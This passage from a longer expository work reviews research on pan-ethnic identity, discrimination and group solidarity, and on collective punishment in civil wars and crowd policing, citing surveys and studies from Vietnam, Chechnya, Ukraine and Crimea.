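Pan-Asian organisations in America have had disputes about who benefits. Espiritu reports that Filipinos, South Asians and Southeast Asians accused the more established Chinese and Japanese Americans of monopolising funds and jobs meant for everyone. When Congress moved to cut welfare for immigrants in the 1990s, many affluent Asian Americans saw it as a problem for refugees and the elderly. Many took an interest only when they learned that the bill would also have made legal immigrants ineligible for student loans and grants.

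### How many people use the label

Most people in these categories still describe themselves mainly by national origin. The table gives the label that people used most often or preferred. The first row comes from a multi-city survey that Espiritu cites, and the others come from Pew Research Center surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *Latino or Hispanic?* (2012) reported the earlier Hispanic survey, and Salud America!'s *How Do Latinos in the U.S. View Their Identity?* reported the later one.

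| Survey | National origin, alone or with "American" | Pan-ethnic label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian Americans, 2000 | 64% | 15% |
| Hispanics, published 2012 | a majority | about 25% |
| Asian adults, 2022–23 | 52% | 28% |
| Hispanic adults, October 2025 | 53% | at most 29% |

The last figure is the share left after subtracting the 53 percent who use their origin or heritage and the 18 percent who mostly call themselves "American". The two surveys of Asian Americans used different samples and questions, so the apparent rise from 15 to 28 percent may not be real.

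In October 2025, 84 percent of Hispanic adults told Pew Research Center that they had at some time described themselves with a term such as Hispanic or Latino, and 80 percent had used their country of origin on its own. Many evidently use both, depending on the situation.

Many people also believe they share a fate with the group without calling themselves by its name. Ruiz and colleagues surveyed 7,006 Asian adults in 2022 and 2023, and 90 percent said that Asians in the United States have many different cultures. Sixty percent thought most people passing them on the street would describe them as Asian, and 59 percent said that what happens to Asians in the country affects their own lives at least to some extent. The last figure is about twice the share who mostly call themselves Asian or Asian American. Believing in a shared fate may well matter more for joint action than using the name.

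The sense of common fate is weaker among people who don't feel that the category holds them back. In the 2025 survey, 39 percent of Hispanics who supported Kamala Harris said that being Latino hurts them, compared with 15 percent of those who supported Donald Trump. CALÓ News reports that 69 percent of the Harris supporters considered being Latino important, compared with 42 percent of the Trump supporters. Trump's Hispanic voters were also more likely to say they felt little responsibility to look out for other Hispanics. These differences remained after Pew Research Center (2026) controlled for factors such as income, religion and immigrant generation. The pattern is consistent with the rejection-identification hypothesis, which holds that perceived discrimination strengthens identity, but people's politics could also shape both how they see discrimination and how they see themselves.

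Discrimination pushes only some people toward the wider group. The 2000 survey suggested that it encouraged American-born Asians to identify with other Asians but did not have this effect on immigrants, who appeared to become alienated or frightened. In an experiment by Wu, a threat to Asian participants' identity made their national origin more important to them but did not change how important being Asian was to them.

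## What experiments show about discrimination, threat and solidarity

Surveys show that people who perceive more discrimination often feel closer to their own group, but a single survey can't show which came first. Psychologists have modeled this link and tested parts of the model in experiments. They have also tested whether mistreatment draws people toward other victims and whether a common enemy brings rivals together.

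### The rejection-identification model

Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, proposed the rejection-identification model to explain how people cope with prejudice. It has four paths, each a claim that one thing causes another:

- Seeing prejudice as widespread and lasting lowers a person's well-being, because it means rejection by the dominant group.
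- Seeing prejudice this way also makes the person identify more strongly with their own group, which still accepts them.
- Stronger identification raises well-being, which makes up for part of the harm.
- Seeing prejudice as widespread increases hostility toward the dominant group.

The harm and the benefit partly cancel, so the overall correlation between perceived prejudice and well-being can be close to zero even if both effects are real. For example, suppose one unit of perceived prejudice directly lowers well-being by 0.40 and raises identification by 0.30, and one unit of identification raises well-being by 0.50. The indirect benefit is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so the total effect is −0.40 + 0.15 = −0.25.

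Branscombe and colleagues tested the model on 139 African Americans. About half came from an introductory psychology course and the rest from the Black Student Union, churches and other organisations. They read ten situations and estimated how far racial prejudice would explain each if it happened to them. The average estimate was 62 percent, and across situations it ranged from 47 percent for a boss criticising their work to 82 percent for an estate agent showing them houses only in Black neighbourhoods. They also answered questions about past discrimination, identification with their group, hostility toward Whites, self-esteem and negative emotions.

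All paths were statistically significant and in the predicted directions. The total effect of perceived prejudice was −.26 on personal well-being and −.16 on how people felt about belonging to their groups, so identification offset only part of the harm.

The simple correlations were less impressive. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Identification correlated at .26 with past discrimination but only at .09 with expected future prejudice, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Hostility toward Whites correlated at .43 with both. Perceived prejudice was therefore more closely related to hostility toward Whites than to identification with one's own group.

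The participants also belonged to a group that already had a name and its own organisations. A 2003 study by Schmitt, Spears and Branscombe is closer to the case of divided peoples, because it looked at students from 32 countries, few of whom can have thought of themselves as "international students" before leaving home. According to *Coalition or Derogation?* (Craig and Richeson, 2012), the students identified more with that category the more they felt discriminated against because of their nationality.

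The evidence for the direct harm is much stronger. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014), a meta-analysis of 328 effect sizes from 144,246 people, found an average correlation of −.23 between perceived discrimination and well-being. The correlation was still −.15 in studies that followed people over time and controlled for earlier well-being. In experiments, making people think of discrimination as a general condition lowered their well-being by a quarter of a standard deviation, while blaming discrimination for a single setback made no clear difference. Branscombe and colleagues note that lasting, uncontrollable mistreatment can make people feel helpless, and so presumably less likely to resist.

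### Which way the cause runs

A correlation between perceived discrimination and group identity has several possible explanations. Discrimination may strengthen identity, but people who already identify strongly with their group may also notice more discrimination, or blame it more readily when the cause of mistreatment is unclear. A third factor, such as growing up in a politically active family, could produce both.

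Branscombe and colleagues tried to separate the two directions of causation by adding a path from identification to perceived prejudice to their model. The added path had a weight of only .06 and was not significant, while the original path from perceived prejudice to identification stayed significant. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because every answer came from a single questionnaire and an analysis of only 130 people could easily have missed a modest reverse effect. Several rival models with different causes also fitted the data well, though their key paths were not significant.

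Experiments can establish the direction of causation because the researcher decides who thinks about discrimination. Jetten and colleagues found that leading people with body piercings to expect more discrimination made them identify more with others who had piercings. Simon and colleagues found that reminding gay men of their group's low status increased their identification with the gay movement. Perceived rejection can therefore strengthen group identity, at least for as long as an experiment lasts.

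Causation may also run the other way, from group ties to perceived discrimination. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, cite a study by Levin and colleagues in which minority students with friends from their own group perceived more discrimination one to two years later. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other, and a small change in treatment could eventually affect identity more than a short experiment would suggest.

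It may also matter whether people experience the mistreatment themselves. *Perceived group and personal discrimination* (Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 269 African immigrants in Belgium. Identification as African correlated at .18 with discrimination they had personally faced, but only at .08 with discrimination they thought Africans faced in general. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a law against a whole class would do little to strengthen group identity among members who never personally feel its effects.

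Resentment does not always lead to action either. Jasinskaja-Lahti, Celikkol and colleagues surveyed 955 Russian-speakers in Estonia, Finland and Norway for *When Psychological Contract Is Violated*. Those who perceived more discrimination disliked the national majority more and were more willing to confront injustice. But distrust of the majority and a loss of identification with the country made people less willing to do so. Perhaps people who have given up on a country see less point in trying to improve their position in it.

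### Whether victims side with other victims

Even if mistreatment binds people to their own group, it could make them treat other victims either better or worse. Craig and Richeson contrasted two theories. According to social identity threat theory, discrimination lowers the value of a person's group, and people restore it by looking down on other groups. The common ingroup identity model implies that discrimination can make people see themselves as part of a larger disadvantaged group, which they then favour as their own.

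Four small experiments tested these predictions. In three, some participants read a newspaper article about discrimination against their own group, while the others read about left-handedness. The discrimination article did not mention discrimination against Black Americans. Participants then reported how similar they thought Black people were to their group or themselves, and the researchers measured their bias against Black people.

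| Participants | Similarity to Black people (1–7), reminded and control | Anti-Black bias, reminded and control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 Asian American women | 4.25, 3.25 | 3.52, 3.91 (agreement with negative statements, 1–7) |
| 36 Asian Americans | 4.16, 3.29 | 0.48, 0.80 (automatic associations) |
| 25 Latinos | 4.91, 3.89 | 2.88, 3.60 (agreement with negative statements, 1–7) |

In the other experiment, 27 Asian Americans saw a graph of survey answers about their group. Those whose graph included answers about discrimination and negative stereotypes showed less automatic preference for Asian over Black faces. The Latinos who read about discrimination did not rate White people lower, so their warmth toward Black people did not depend on greater dislike of a common enemy.

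All four results favour the common ingroup identity model, but they are fragile. Experiments this small can detect only large effects, so their significant results tend to overstate the size of the effect. The p-values for bias, which measure how surprising such results would be if there were no effect, ranged from .017 to .043, against the usual significance cutoff of .05.

Craig and Richeson also analysed a national survey of 756 Black and 757 Latino Americans, with less encouraging results. Many people evidently recognised that both groups faced discrimination without feeling closer to the other group. People who thought their own group faced more discrimination also tended to think the other group did, with correlations of about .45 among Black respondents and .42 among Latinos. But perceived discrimination against their own group was almost unrelated to how close they felt to the other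 group (.02 and −.04). Black respondents who had personally faced more discrimination felt slightly closer to Latinos (.13), but there was no similar pattern among Latinos.

Reminders of discrimination had the opposite effect when the groups were disadvantaged for different reasons. *Do unto others as others have done unto you?* (Craig, Dehart and colleagues, 2012) found in three studies that reading about sexism increased White women's preference for White people over Black and Latino people. Pacific Standard's *Standing Up for My Group by Kicking Yours* reported on a 2014 paper by Craig and Richeson that used two large surveys and an experiment. It found that African Americans, Asian Americans and Latinos were less likely to support gay equality if they believed their own ethnic group faced discrimination.

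Craig and Brown (2024) review this work in *Relations among Marginalized Groups* and conclude that reminders of racism tend to improve attitudes toward other racial minorities, while reminders of disadvantage on one dimension can worsen attitudes toward people disadvantaged on another, such as sexuality.

But a shared dimension isn't enough, as England's Presbyterians and Catholics illustrate. A study by Warner and colleagues, described by Craig and Brown, may help explain why. People who thought about what their group could learn from its historical mistreatment felt more obliged to help other victims. This backfired when they saw the other victims as hostile to their own group, which fits Simmel's threshold.

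### Similarity, status and competition over suffering

Groups disadvantaged for different reasons can still unite if someone points out a similarity between their experiences. In experiments by Cortland and colleagues (2017), some straight Asian Americans read about old laws against interracial marriage, which defenders of the laws had called immoral. They then felt warmer toward gay people and supported same-sex marriage more than those who had read negative information about Asian Americans unrelated to racism. Black Americans also supported same-sex marriage more when the researchers described it as a civil rights issue rather than a gay rights issue.

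In experiments by Efrén Pérez and colleagues, Asian and Hispanic Americans who read about marginalisation that the groups shared expressed more solidarity with people of colour. Asian participants also became more supportive of unauthorised immigrants, whom Americans often associate with Hispanics, and Hispanic participants became more supportive of highly skilled immigrants, whom Americans often associate with Asians. This is stronger evidence of solidarity than warmer feelings would be, because each group supported a policy that mainly helped the other. But participants could express this support without giving anything up, and the articles had already pointed out what the groups had in common. In real life, an organiser has to persuade people that they have something in common, often while somebody else tells them the opposite.

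People can also infer, without being told, that they share another group's fate. In an experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, Asian Americans read about a company accused either of prejudice against a Hispanic employee or of environmental misconduct. Those who read about the alleged prejudice expected the company's managers to treat Asian Americans less fairly too. But fear of being the next victim can also make people keep their distance from the targeted group, as it did with Chinese Americans in 1941.

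Concern about status can outweigh similarity. In another study by Pérez and colleagues, Hispanic Americans read that their group was losing ground in education, politics and business, and that it was similar to Black Americans. They then expressed more prejudice against Black people than participants who had read nothing. So did Hispanic participants who read that their group was gaining ground, especially liberals. Craig and Brown suggest that any instability in the ranking of groups might have this effect, but note that only one study has examined this. If they are right, a reform that improves one group's position could damage its relations with others even before anyone tries to exploit the difference.

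A powerful audience can have a similar effect. Shapiro and colleagues asked Black men to evaluate a Native American job applicant. The men expressed more prejudice when they expected a group of White men, on whom they depended in the experiment, to see their evaluations. A ruler's subjects may therefore appear more hostile to one another when he is watching than they are in private.

Competitive victimhood is the effort to show that one's own group has suffered more than a rival group. It makes people argue over suffering they might have shared. Suppose a government evicts two villages to build a dam, then offers compensation only to the village that lost more. Each village now has a reason to belittle the other's losses, even though the evictions were equal.

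Related experiments by Brown and Craig show that hearing about others' disadvantages can make people think more about their own. Lower-class White Americans who read about racial inequality reported more discrimination against their own social groups, including discrimination based on class. Upper-class people of colour who read about class inequality reported more discrimination based on race. Brown and Craig think this could lead to solidarity if people conclude that they have something in common, or to competitive victimhood if they already see the other group as a rival.

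### Experiments with common enemies

Muzafer Sherif's 1954 Robbers Cave study is the best-known demonstration that hostile groups can reconcile. He divided boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete until they became hostile. The hostility subsided after he gave them problems they could only solve together, such as restoring the camp's water supply. But the boys had known each other for only a few weeks, and they were solving shared problems rather than resisting anyone who ruled them.

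Later experiments isolated the effect of a common threat. Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019) showed participants the faces or names of several speakers alongside their statements, and later asked who had said what. The mistakes show how people sort others into groups. If a study has four Jewish and four Arab speakers, a participant who wrongly attributes an Arab's statement by guessing at random among the other seven speakers has a three in seven chance of naming another Arab. If most of these mistakes name Arabs, the participant remembered the speaker's ethnicity better than the individual.

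Flade explains for SPSP that participants made fewer such mistakes when the speakers were discussing a common threat such as terrorism or disease. This held for race and gender, and even for Israeli Jewish and Arab participants when the speakers were discussing the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The speakers did not have to like one another or cooperate for this to happen. A common threat seems to make people pay less attention to group differences, but the task did not test whether they would help members of the other group.

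A common enemy can also push groups further apart. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats. Each read an article about threats from Iran, Russia and China, about Fourth of July celebrations, or about ancient drawings. They then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had a college education and saw an estimate supposedly from a member of the other party. It actually came from a computer program that always answered about 50 points away from the participant's own estimate. Participants could then revise their estimates, and they earned more for accuracy.

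Republicans who had read about the foreign threats moved less toward the supposed Democrat's estimate than those who had read about the drawings. Democrats showed no significant difference. The reason seems to be that American identity, which was supposed to cover both parties, meant different things to each. A survey after the task found that the threat article made Republicans identify more strongly as American but no more with Democrats, while Democrats who read it identified less as American.

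In January 2020, while the study was running, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani. Republicans who took part afterward learned even less from Democrats, whichever article they had read, but people who signed up in January may have differed from those who signed up in autumn. The task is also a narrow test of solidarity, because someone who distrusts a Democrat's knowledge of immigration might still cooperate with Democrats against Iran. And ignoring an estimate 50 points away from one's own can be sensible.

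Kaiser and Seier (2023), in *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?*, found a small unifying effect in the spring of 2022. They had 1,403 American partisans read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a threat to the United States, about disagreement between the parties over the invasion, or about raindrops on windscreens, and then rate both parties from 0 to 100. Those who read about raindrops rated their own party 51.4 points above the other, and the threat article reduced this gap by 2.9 points. The reduction was significant in the main analysis (one-sided p = .034), but not in a simpler test without control variables (p = .104).

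The participants also played a game for money with a partner from each party. If both chose one option, the participant received 35 cents and the partner 5. If both chose the other, the participant received 15 cents and the partner 35. If their choices differed, neither earned anything. Participants in the control group chose the option that was better for the partner 40.3 percent of the time. The threat article raised that by about 6.5 percentage points, and the increase was about the same whichever party the partner belonged to. The threat therefore seems to have made people more cooperative in general, without making them treat the two parties more equally.

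The studies used different enemies and measured different behaviour, so we can't tell from them which difference explains their results. Whether the parties agreed about the enemy may have mattered, since large majorities of both supported sanctions on Russia, while the killing of Suleimani was controversial. But in Kaiser and Seier's experiment, the article that emphasised partisan disagreement had about the same effect as the one that emphasised the threat.

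Scarcity may be another condition. Miao, Liu and colleagues ran three studies of pandemics and earthquakes in *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises?*. When people thought resources were plentiful, a common threat increased cooperation between groups, for example in controlling outbreaks and building public medical systems. The effect weakened when they thought resources were scarce. Scarcity is hard to separate from oppression, because a ruler who takes grain from two peoples gives them a common grievance but also leaves them less grain to share.

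### Whether the threat is to the group or the individual

In some experiments, describing the same threat differently changed how people responded. Weisel and Zultan (2021) argue in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* that people help their group when they think the group is in danger, but look after themselves when they think they personally are in danger.

These experiments build on a collective action game in which three people each choose whether to keep their money or contribute it to benefit their group. In a conflict version with two groups of three, each contribution also takes money from the other group. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found in 1994 that players contributed 54.7 percent of the time in the conflict version and 27.2 percent of the time without the conflict, although the incentives within each group were the same in both versions.

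Weisel and Zultan kept the payoffs the same and changed the instructions. The group wording told players that their earnings depended on how their group's total contributions compared with the other group's. The individual wording told them that each contribution by the other group would reduce their own earnings. With the group wording, conflict raised contributions from 33 to 55 percent among players who tended to care about others' payoffs, though it had little effect overall. With the individual wording, conflict reduced contributions from 61 to 31 percent.

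In a later experiment, players contributed 48 percent of their tokens under group threat and 38 percent under individual threat. Among the groups that could chat first, those that talked more about defending their members contributed more under group threat but less under individual threat. Talk of harming or competing with the other side was unrelated to contributions in either version.

The pattern may extend beyond the laboratory. Americans rallied behind President Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but those with personal ties to people who died were less likely to support him. Charitable giving in the United States generally rose after mass shootings, but fell in the places where they happened. These differences could have other causes, such as grief or the cost of recovery, so Weisel and Zultan rely more on the games.

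If these results carry over to rulers, villagers would cooperate more if a ruler announced a tax on the whole village than if each household got its own bill for the same amount. A similar shift from individual to group threat may help explain why strangers in a crowd unite when police charge at all of them. A threat can also affect how people act differently from how strongly they identify with a group. Among the Africans in Belgium, personal discrimination was the kind that went with stronger identification, but people who identify more strongly with a group may still protect their own money first when the danger feels personal.

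### Friendly contact with the advantaged group

Friendship between members of advantaged and disadvantaged groups usually reduces prejudice, but some psychologists worry that it also makes the disadvantaged less willing to demand change. A worker who likes his employer may find it harder to believe that employers as a class are unjust, or feel uncomfortable joining a strike. Reimer and Sengupta tested this idea with 98 studies covering 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups.

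On average, people who had more contact with the advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice (r = −.07). They also took, or intended to take, slightly less collective action (−.06) and supported policies to help their own group slightly less (−.07). A correlation of .07 accounts for about half a percent of the differences between people. Depending on the outcome, 25 to 36 percent of the studies found the opposite relationship. One study found that Inuit who had more exposure to non-indigenous Canadians perceived more discrimination against their group, perhaps because they had more opportunity to compare the two groups' lives.

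Friendly contact may not be the cause of the small average effect. People with many pleasant encounters tend to have fewer unpleasant ones, and unpleasant encounters are associated with stronger support for change. Once Reimer and Sengupta controlled for unpleasant contact, pleasant contact was no longer associated with the three outcomes. A worker with a kind employer may therefore be less inclined to strike mainly because he has less experience of cruel ones.

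## Punishing everyone for the acts of some

A worker with a kind employer has something to lose by going on strike, and so does anyone who defies a harsh power that leaves the obedient alone. If that power punishes people regardless of what they do, such as by burning houses chosen by lot in the occupied town, the obedient have much less to lose by resisting.

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Kalyvas calls violence selective when the attacker tries to establish individual guilt, and indiscriminate when guilt by association is enough. He quotes the German command in occupied Greece, which announced that if it could not find the guilty, it would hold people with no connection to the act jointly responsible.

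Indiscriminate violence can still treat groups differently. An army that shells only one group's villages may drive the villagers toward rebels from their own group without giving the other group any reason to help.

### What obedience is worth

Suppose a punishment does 10 units of harm to its victim and half of a village's residents are rebels. An army with good informers punishes each rebel with probability 0.5 and each obedient villager with probability 0.1. On average, a rebel suffers 5 units of harm and an obedient villager suffers 1, so obeying reduces a villager's expected harm by 4 units.

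Now suppose the army loses its informers and punishes people at random. It still punishes 30 percent of the village, but everyone faces the same probability of 0.3. Rebels and obedient villagers each lose 3 on average, so obeying does not reduce a villager's expected loss.

The rebels may also be able to shelter their members, for example by warning them of raids. If this cuts a rebel's risk to 0.2 while obedient villagers still face 0.3, joining becomes the safer choice, with an expected loss of 2 instead of 3.

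| Who faces the punishment | Obedience saves, if punishment costs 10 | Obedience saves, if punishment costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly rebels (0.5 and 0.1) | 4 | 8 |
| Everyone equally (0.3 and 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly the obedient (0.2 and 0.3) | −1 | −2 |

The last column shows that harsher punishments make obedience more attractive if punishment depends on conduct, and make rebellion more attractive if the rebels can offer shelter. An army that doubles the penalty when random punishment is failing may therefore drive more people to join the rebels.

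Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) use this reasoning in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* to question how far the collective action problem applies to insurgencies. The problem arises only if joining is riskier than staying out. In the village tax example, a household that paid was safe from the fine, but civilians in a guerrilla war often have no safe option. Soldiers whose own side turns on them don't have one either, like the Black troops serving France in Saint-Domingue whom the French killed in 1802.

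People who join a rebellion for safety may feel no solidarity with the other rebels. Kalyvas and Kocher cite Jocelyn Viterna's research on El Salvador's civil war, where many women joined the guerrillas mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign. Viterna calls them "reluctant" guerrillas. Joining also brings hardships that the arithmetic leaves out, such as hunger and an abandoned farm. If these outweigh the 1 that a villager gains in safety, he will stay home.

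### Demolitions with and without an attacker

Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, comes closest to separating a punishment's severity from its link to conduct. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor's *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015) compares two kinds of demolition. Punitive demolitions destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and of people who helped organise attacks. Precautionary demolitions destroyed houses because of their location, regardless of what the owners had done.

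A family lost its home either way, but the effects were opposite. Suicide attacks decreased immediately after punitive demolitions and increased after precautionary ones.

Punitive demolitions were still a form of collective punishment, since the attacker was usually dead and his relatives lost the house. But a man considering an attack could protect his family's home by not carrying it out, whereas someone whose house was demolished because of its location could do nothing to prevent it. The result suggests that punishing innocent people can deter an attack if the potential attacker cares about them and his choice determines whether they suffer.

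However, the army did not choose houses at random. Precautionary demolitions may have accompanied other military action that also provoked attacks, so the link to conduct may not fully explain why the two kinds of demolition had different effects.

### How dangerous it was to stay out

Kalyvas and Kocher tested their argument on the Phoenix Program, an American and South Vietnamese effort to identify and then capture or kill secret agents of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. The case was difficult for their argument because Phoenix was meant to be selective. Its files on individuals included aliases, birthplaces and sometimes fingerprints.

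From 1971, Phoenix marked a suspect as confirmed if three independent sources or one "irrefutable" source had identified him. These suspects had a surprisingly good chance of escaping:

| Status when the files closed | Confirmed (8,079 people) | Unconfirmed (50,889 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.4% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| At large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

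Kalyvas and Kocher infer that most confirmed suspects were real agents, protected by safe houses and warnings of raids, while many unconfirmed suspects were innocent people with no such protection. Some had been denounced by people who owed them money or by suitors they had rejected. Using a simple mathematical model, they estimate that Phoenix killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. For killings alone, the estimate is at least 4.7 to one.

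The ratios are less certain than the figures in the table, because they come from a model in which guilt explains the whole difference between the two columns. The difference could also arise if confirmation took time, because only suspects who survived long enough would then be confirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher reply that Phoenix kept collecting information on captured suspects but rarely confirmed them, and that the gap persisted until late 1972. They had no data on whether the program's mistakes drove anyone to join the Viet Cong.

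In the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, the two sides killed nearly 5 percent of civilian men of military age between September 1943 and September 1944. About 4 percent of the local rebels died in action, as did 4.7 percent of the local militiamen who fought for the Germans.

The small difference makes it hard to argue that staying at home was much safer than fighting, though only 20 rebels died, too few to establish that fighting was safer. The rebels killed about as many civilians as the Germans and their militias did, so people who stayed out of the fighting were in danger from both sides.

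A villager elsewhere in Greece recalled a German raid that caught men with no connection to the partisans. These men thought they had nothing to fear and slept at home, while those who worked with the partisans slept outside the village at night.

Rebels can exploit a government's indiscriminate attacks. The Viet Cong punished some tax evaders by forcing them to stay in hamlets that the government was shelling. The insurgents could thus offer safety to supporters and leave the government to punish everyone else.

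### Bombing in Vietnam

For a long time, the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires in civil wars rested more on stories than on comparisons. Kalyvas himself called it a conjecture. It is hard to test because armies use more violence where the rebels are already strong, so rebel strength seen after an attack may have prompted the attack rather than resulted from it.

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, studied more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam. The American military rated who controlled each hamlet on a five-point scale. The researchers looked at bombing in September 1969, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2011). Over six months, hamlets with more bombing moved further toward Viet Cong control. The result held when the researchers matched similar hamlets and when they used other statistical methods to account for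 differences between them. But these methods cannot rule out every difference that might have led pilots to bomb one hamlet and not another.

Dell and Querubin found a cleaner comparison in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* (2018). American planners used an algorithm that combined answers to 169 questions into a security score for each hamlet, from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). The algorithm calculated a continuous score, but planners received it rounded to a whole number.

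A hamlet scoring 1.49 was almost identical to one scoring 1.51, but their scores were rounded to 1 and 2, which made the first more likely to be a bombing target. If two such hamlets later diverged, the bombing is a much better explanation than their earlier loyalties.

Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced participation in noncommunist civic groups. Their comparison is strictly valid only for hamlets close to a rounding threshold, so a stronghold far from any threshold might have reacted differently.

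The study also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on overwhelming firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other put more effort into winning local support. The Army's approach appears to have led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes toward the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker than the first because the two services differed in more than their use of firepower.

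### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite for Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005. Gunners at the Shali base fired at random intervals to make movement dangerous for insurgents. At Khankala, much of the shelling came from drunk soldiers or accidents. Lyall argued that the shells therefore hit villages close to randomly.

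He matched each of 159 artillery strikes with a similar village that had not been shelled. The matching used eight characteristics, such as population, poverty and altitude, together with recent insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike:

| Villages | Average attacks before | Average attacks after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
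| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.51 attacks per village, or about 24 percent of the earlier level. Across all shelled villages, this amounts to about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 28 to 136. Strikes that killed people were followed by fewer attacks.

Insurgents might have moved to neighbouring villages, so Lyall also compared the neighbours of shelled villages with the neighbours of villages that were not shelled. He found no significant difference. He also found no sign that revenge built slowly over the 90 days, since the first attack after a strike was most likely in the first two weeks. He warned against extending the result to longer periods, and he could not compare shelling with an attempt to win local support.

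A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva questioned whether this pattern of artillery fire was random. Commanders could have acted on information about villages that Lyall could not measure.

If the shelling was random, the study has a different problem. All 147 settlements lay within range of the guns, so people in the villages that escaped had reason to expect that theirs might be next. Comparing shelled villages with the others can show what happened after shells landed, but not how living under the threat affected all the villages together, which matters more for common fate.

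Kocher and colleagues also object to Lyall's use of attack counts. Insurgents have little need to attack in a place they completely control, so fewer attacks can mean that they are weak or that they have won. Kocher and colleagues' own study measured control rather than attacks.

### Protection, organisation and scale

Punished villagers can act together against the rebels as well as against those punishing them, which resolves part of the disagreement. They share an interest in stopping the punishment, and one way to stop it is to get rid of the rebels who provoke it. Villagers in Guatemala and Mozambique formed civil-defence groups against insurgents. Elsewhere, villagers petitioned rebels to stop their attacks, or whole villages went over to the government. Collective punishment can therefore unite villagers in ways that help the punisher.

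This depends partly on how the rebels are organised. Chechen fighters mostly operated from their own villages and needed their neighbours' help, so the neighbours could pressure them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, which made it much harder for one hamlet to influence them. Kocher and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the conflicting results. Two wars are too few to test the idea, but it fits Kalyvas and Kocher's expectation that when weak rebels cannot protect civilians, the civilians flee or, if they can, change sides.

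Kalyvas also argues that random terror can paralyse people under a dictatorship, where they have nobody else to turn to, but in a civil war a rival can offer them protection.

The amount of violence may also matter. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study by Yuri Zhukov, who examined 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, and checked the findings against data from 71 other countries. The study suggests that a government is worst off when it uses enough repression to anger people but not enough to deprive the rebels of the means to fight.

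In Vietnam's Dinh Tuong province, massive shelling drove people into government camps even though they hated the Americans, and the Viet Cong lost the villages that had supported them. Emptying the countryside may reduce attacks because hardly anybody is left to help the rebels, not because people have become more willing to obey.

### After the threat has passed

Ninety days or six months may be too short to show what people do once they are no longer afraid. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) follows eight decades of local political behaviour in Ukraine. More than three million people starved to death there between 1932 and 1934, after Stalin's government seized grain and punished whole communities.

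Communities that suffered more from the famine behaved more loyally when Moscow could punish opposition, and less loyally when it could not. The same violence therefore produced both obedience and opposition at different times, as Kuran's account of hidden opinions would predict.

Punishment can affect identity for just as long. In May 1944, the Soviet government deported the Crimean Tatars to Central Asia and other distant regions, accusing the whole people of collaborating with the Germans. The deportees included Party members and men who had fought in the Red Army.

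Seventy years after the Soviet Union deported the Crimean Tatars, Lupu and Peisakhin surveyed several generations of Tatar families for *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations* (2017). Descendants of those who had suffered more identified more strongly as Crimean Tatars, were more hostile to Russia and participated more in politics.

Almost every Tatar was deported, regardless of conduct, so the survey mostly compares degrees of suffering. We can't use it to learn what a selective punishment would have done. Politically active families may also have preserved their memories of the deportation more carefully. And the Tatars were already one people, so the results concern the strength of an existing identity, not whether punishment can create one among strangers.

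### Crowds and the police

The social psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury developed an account of how police can turn a crowd of strangers into a group within hours. A crowd usually begins as a mixture of people, most of whom have no wish to fight. But some police officers regard them all as dangerous, and after a few people throw bottles, they charge everyone or block everyone's way out.

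Peaceful members of the crowd now face the same danger as the bottle-throwers and see the police as the aggressors. They begin to think of the crowd as one group, and because they expect other members to support them, they feel able to resist. The police take the resistance as proof that they were right about the crowd, and use more force.

Studies of a student protest at Westminster in 1988 and the London poll tax riot of 1990 found this pattern in footage and participants' accounts. People who have fought the police have a reason to say the police started it, but the footage provides some check on their accounts. Besides weighing the likely punishment, someone may join in because he thinks the police have no right to attack him, even when running away would be safer.

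The 2004 European football championship in Portugal made it possible to compare two styles of policing. In the cities that hosted matches, the Public Security Police put officers in ordinary uniforms among the fans, kept riot squads out of sight and tried to act only against people who caused trouble. The Republican National Guard, which policed other areas, relied more on visible force.

Stott and colleagues reported in 2007 that there was no major disorder involving England fans in the match cities. Two riots broke out in the resort of Albufeira, where the National Guard was in charge. In the match cities, fans tended to see the police as fair, and some restrained other fans who were looking for a fight. The peaceful majority sided with the police against the troublemakers, which is roughly the reverse of what happens when police charge a whole crowd.

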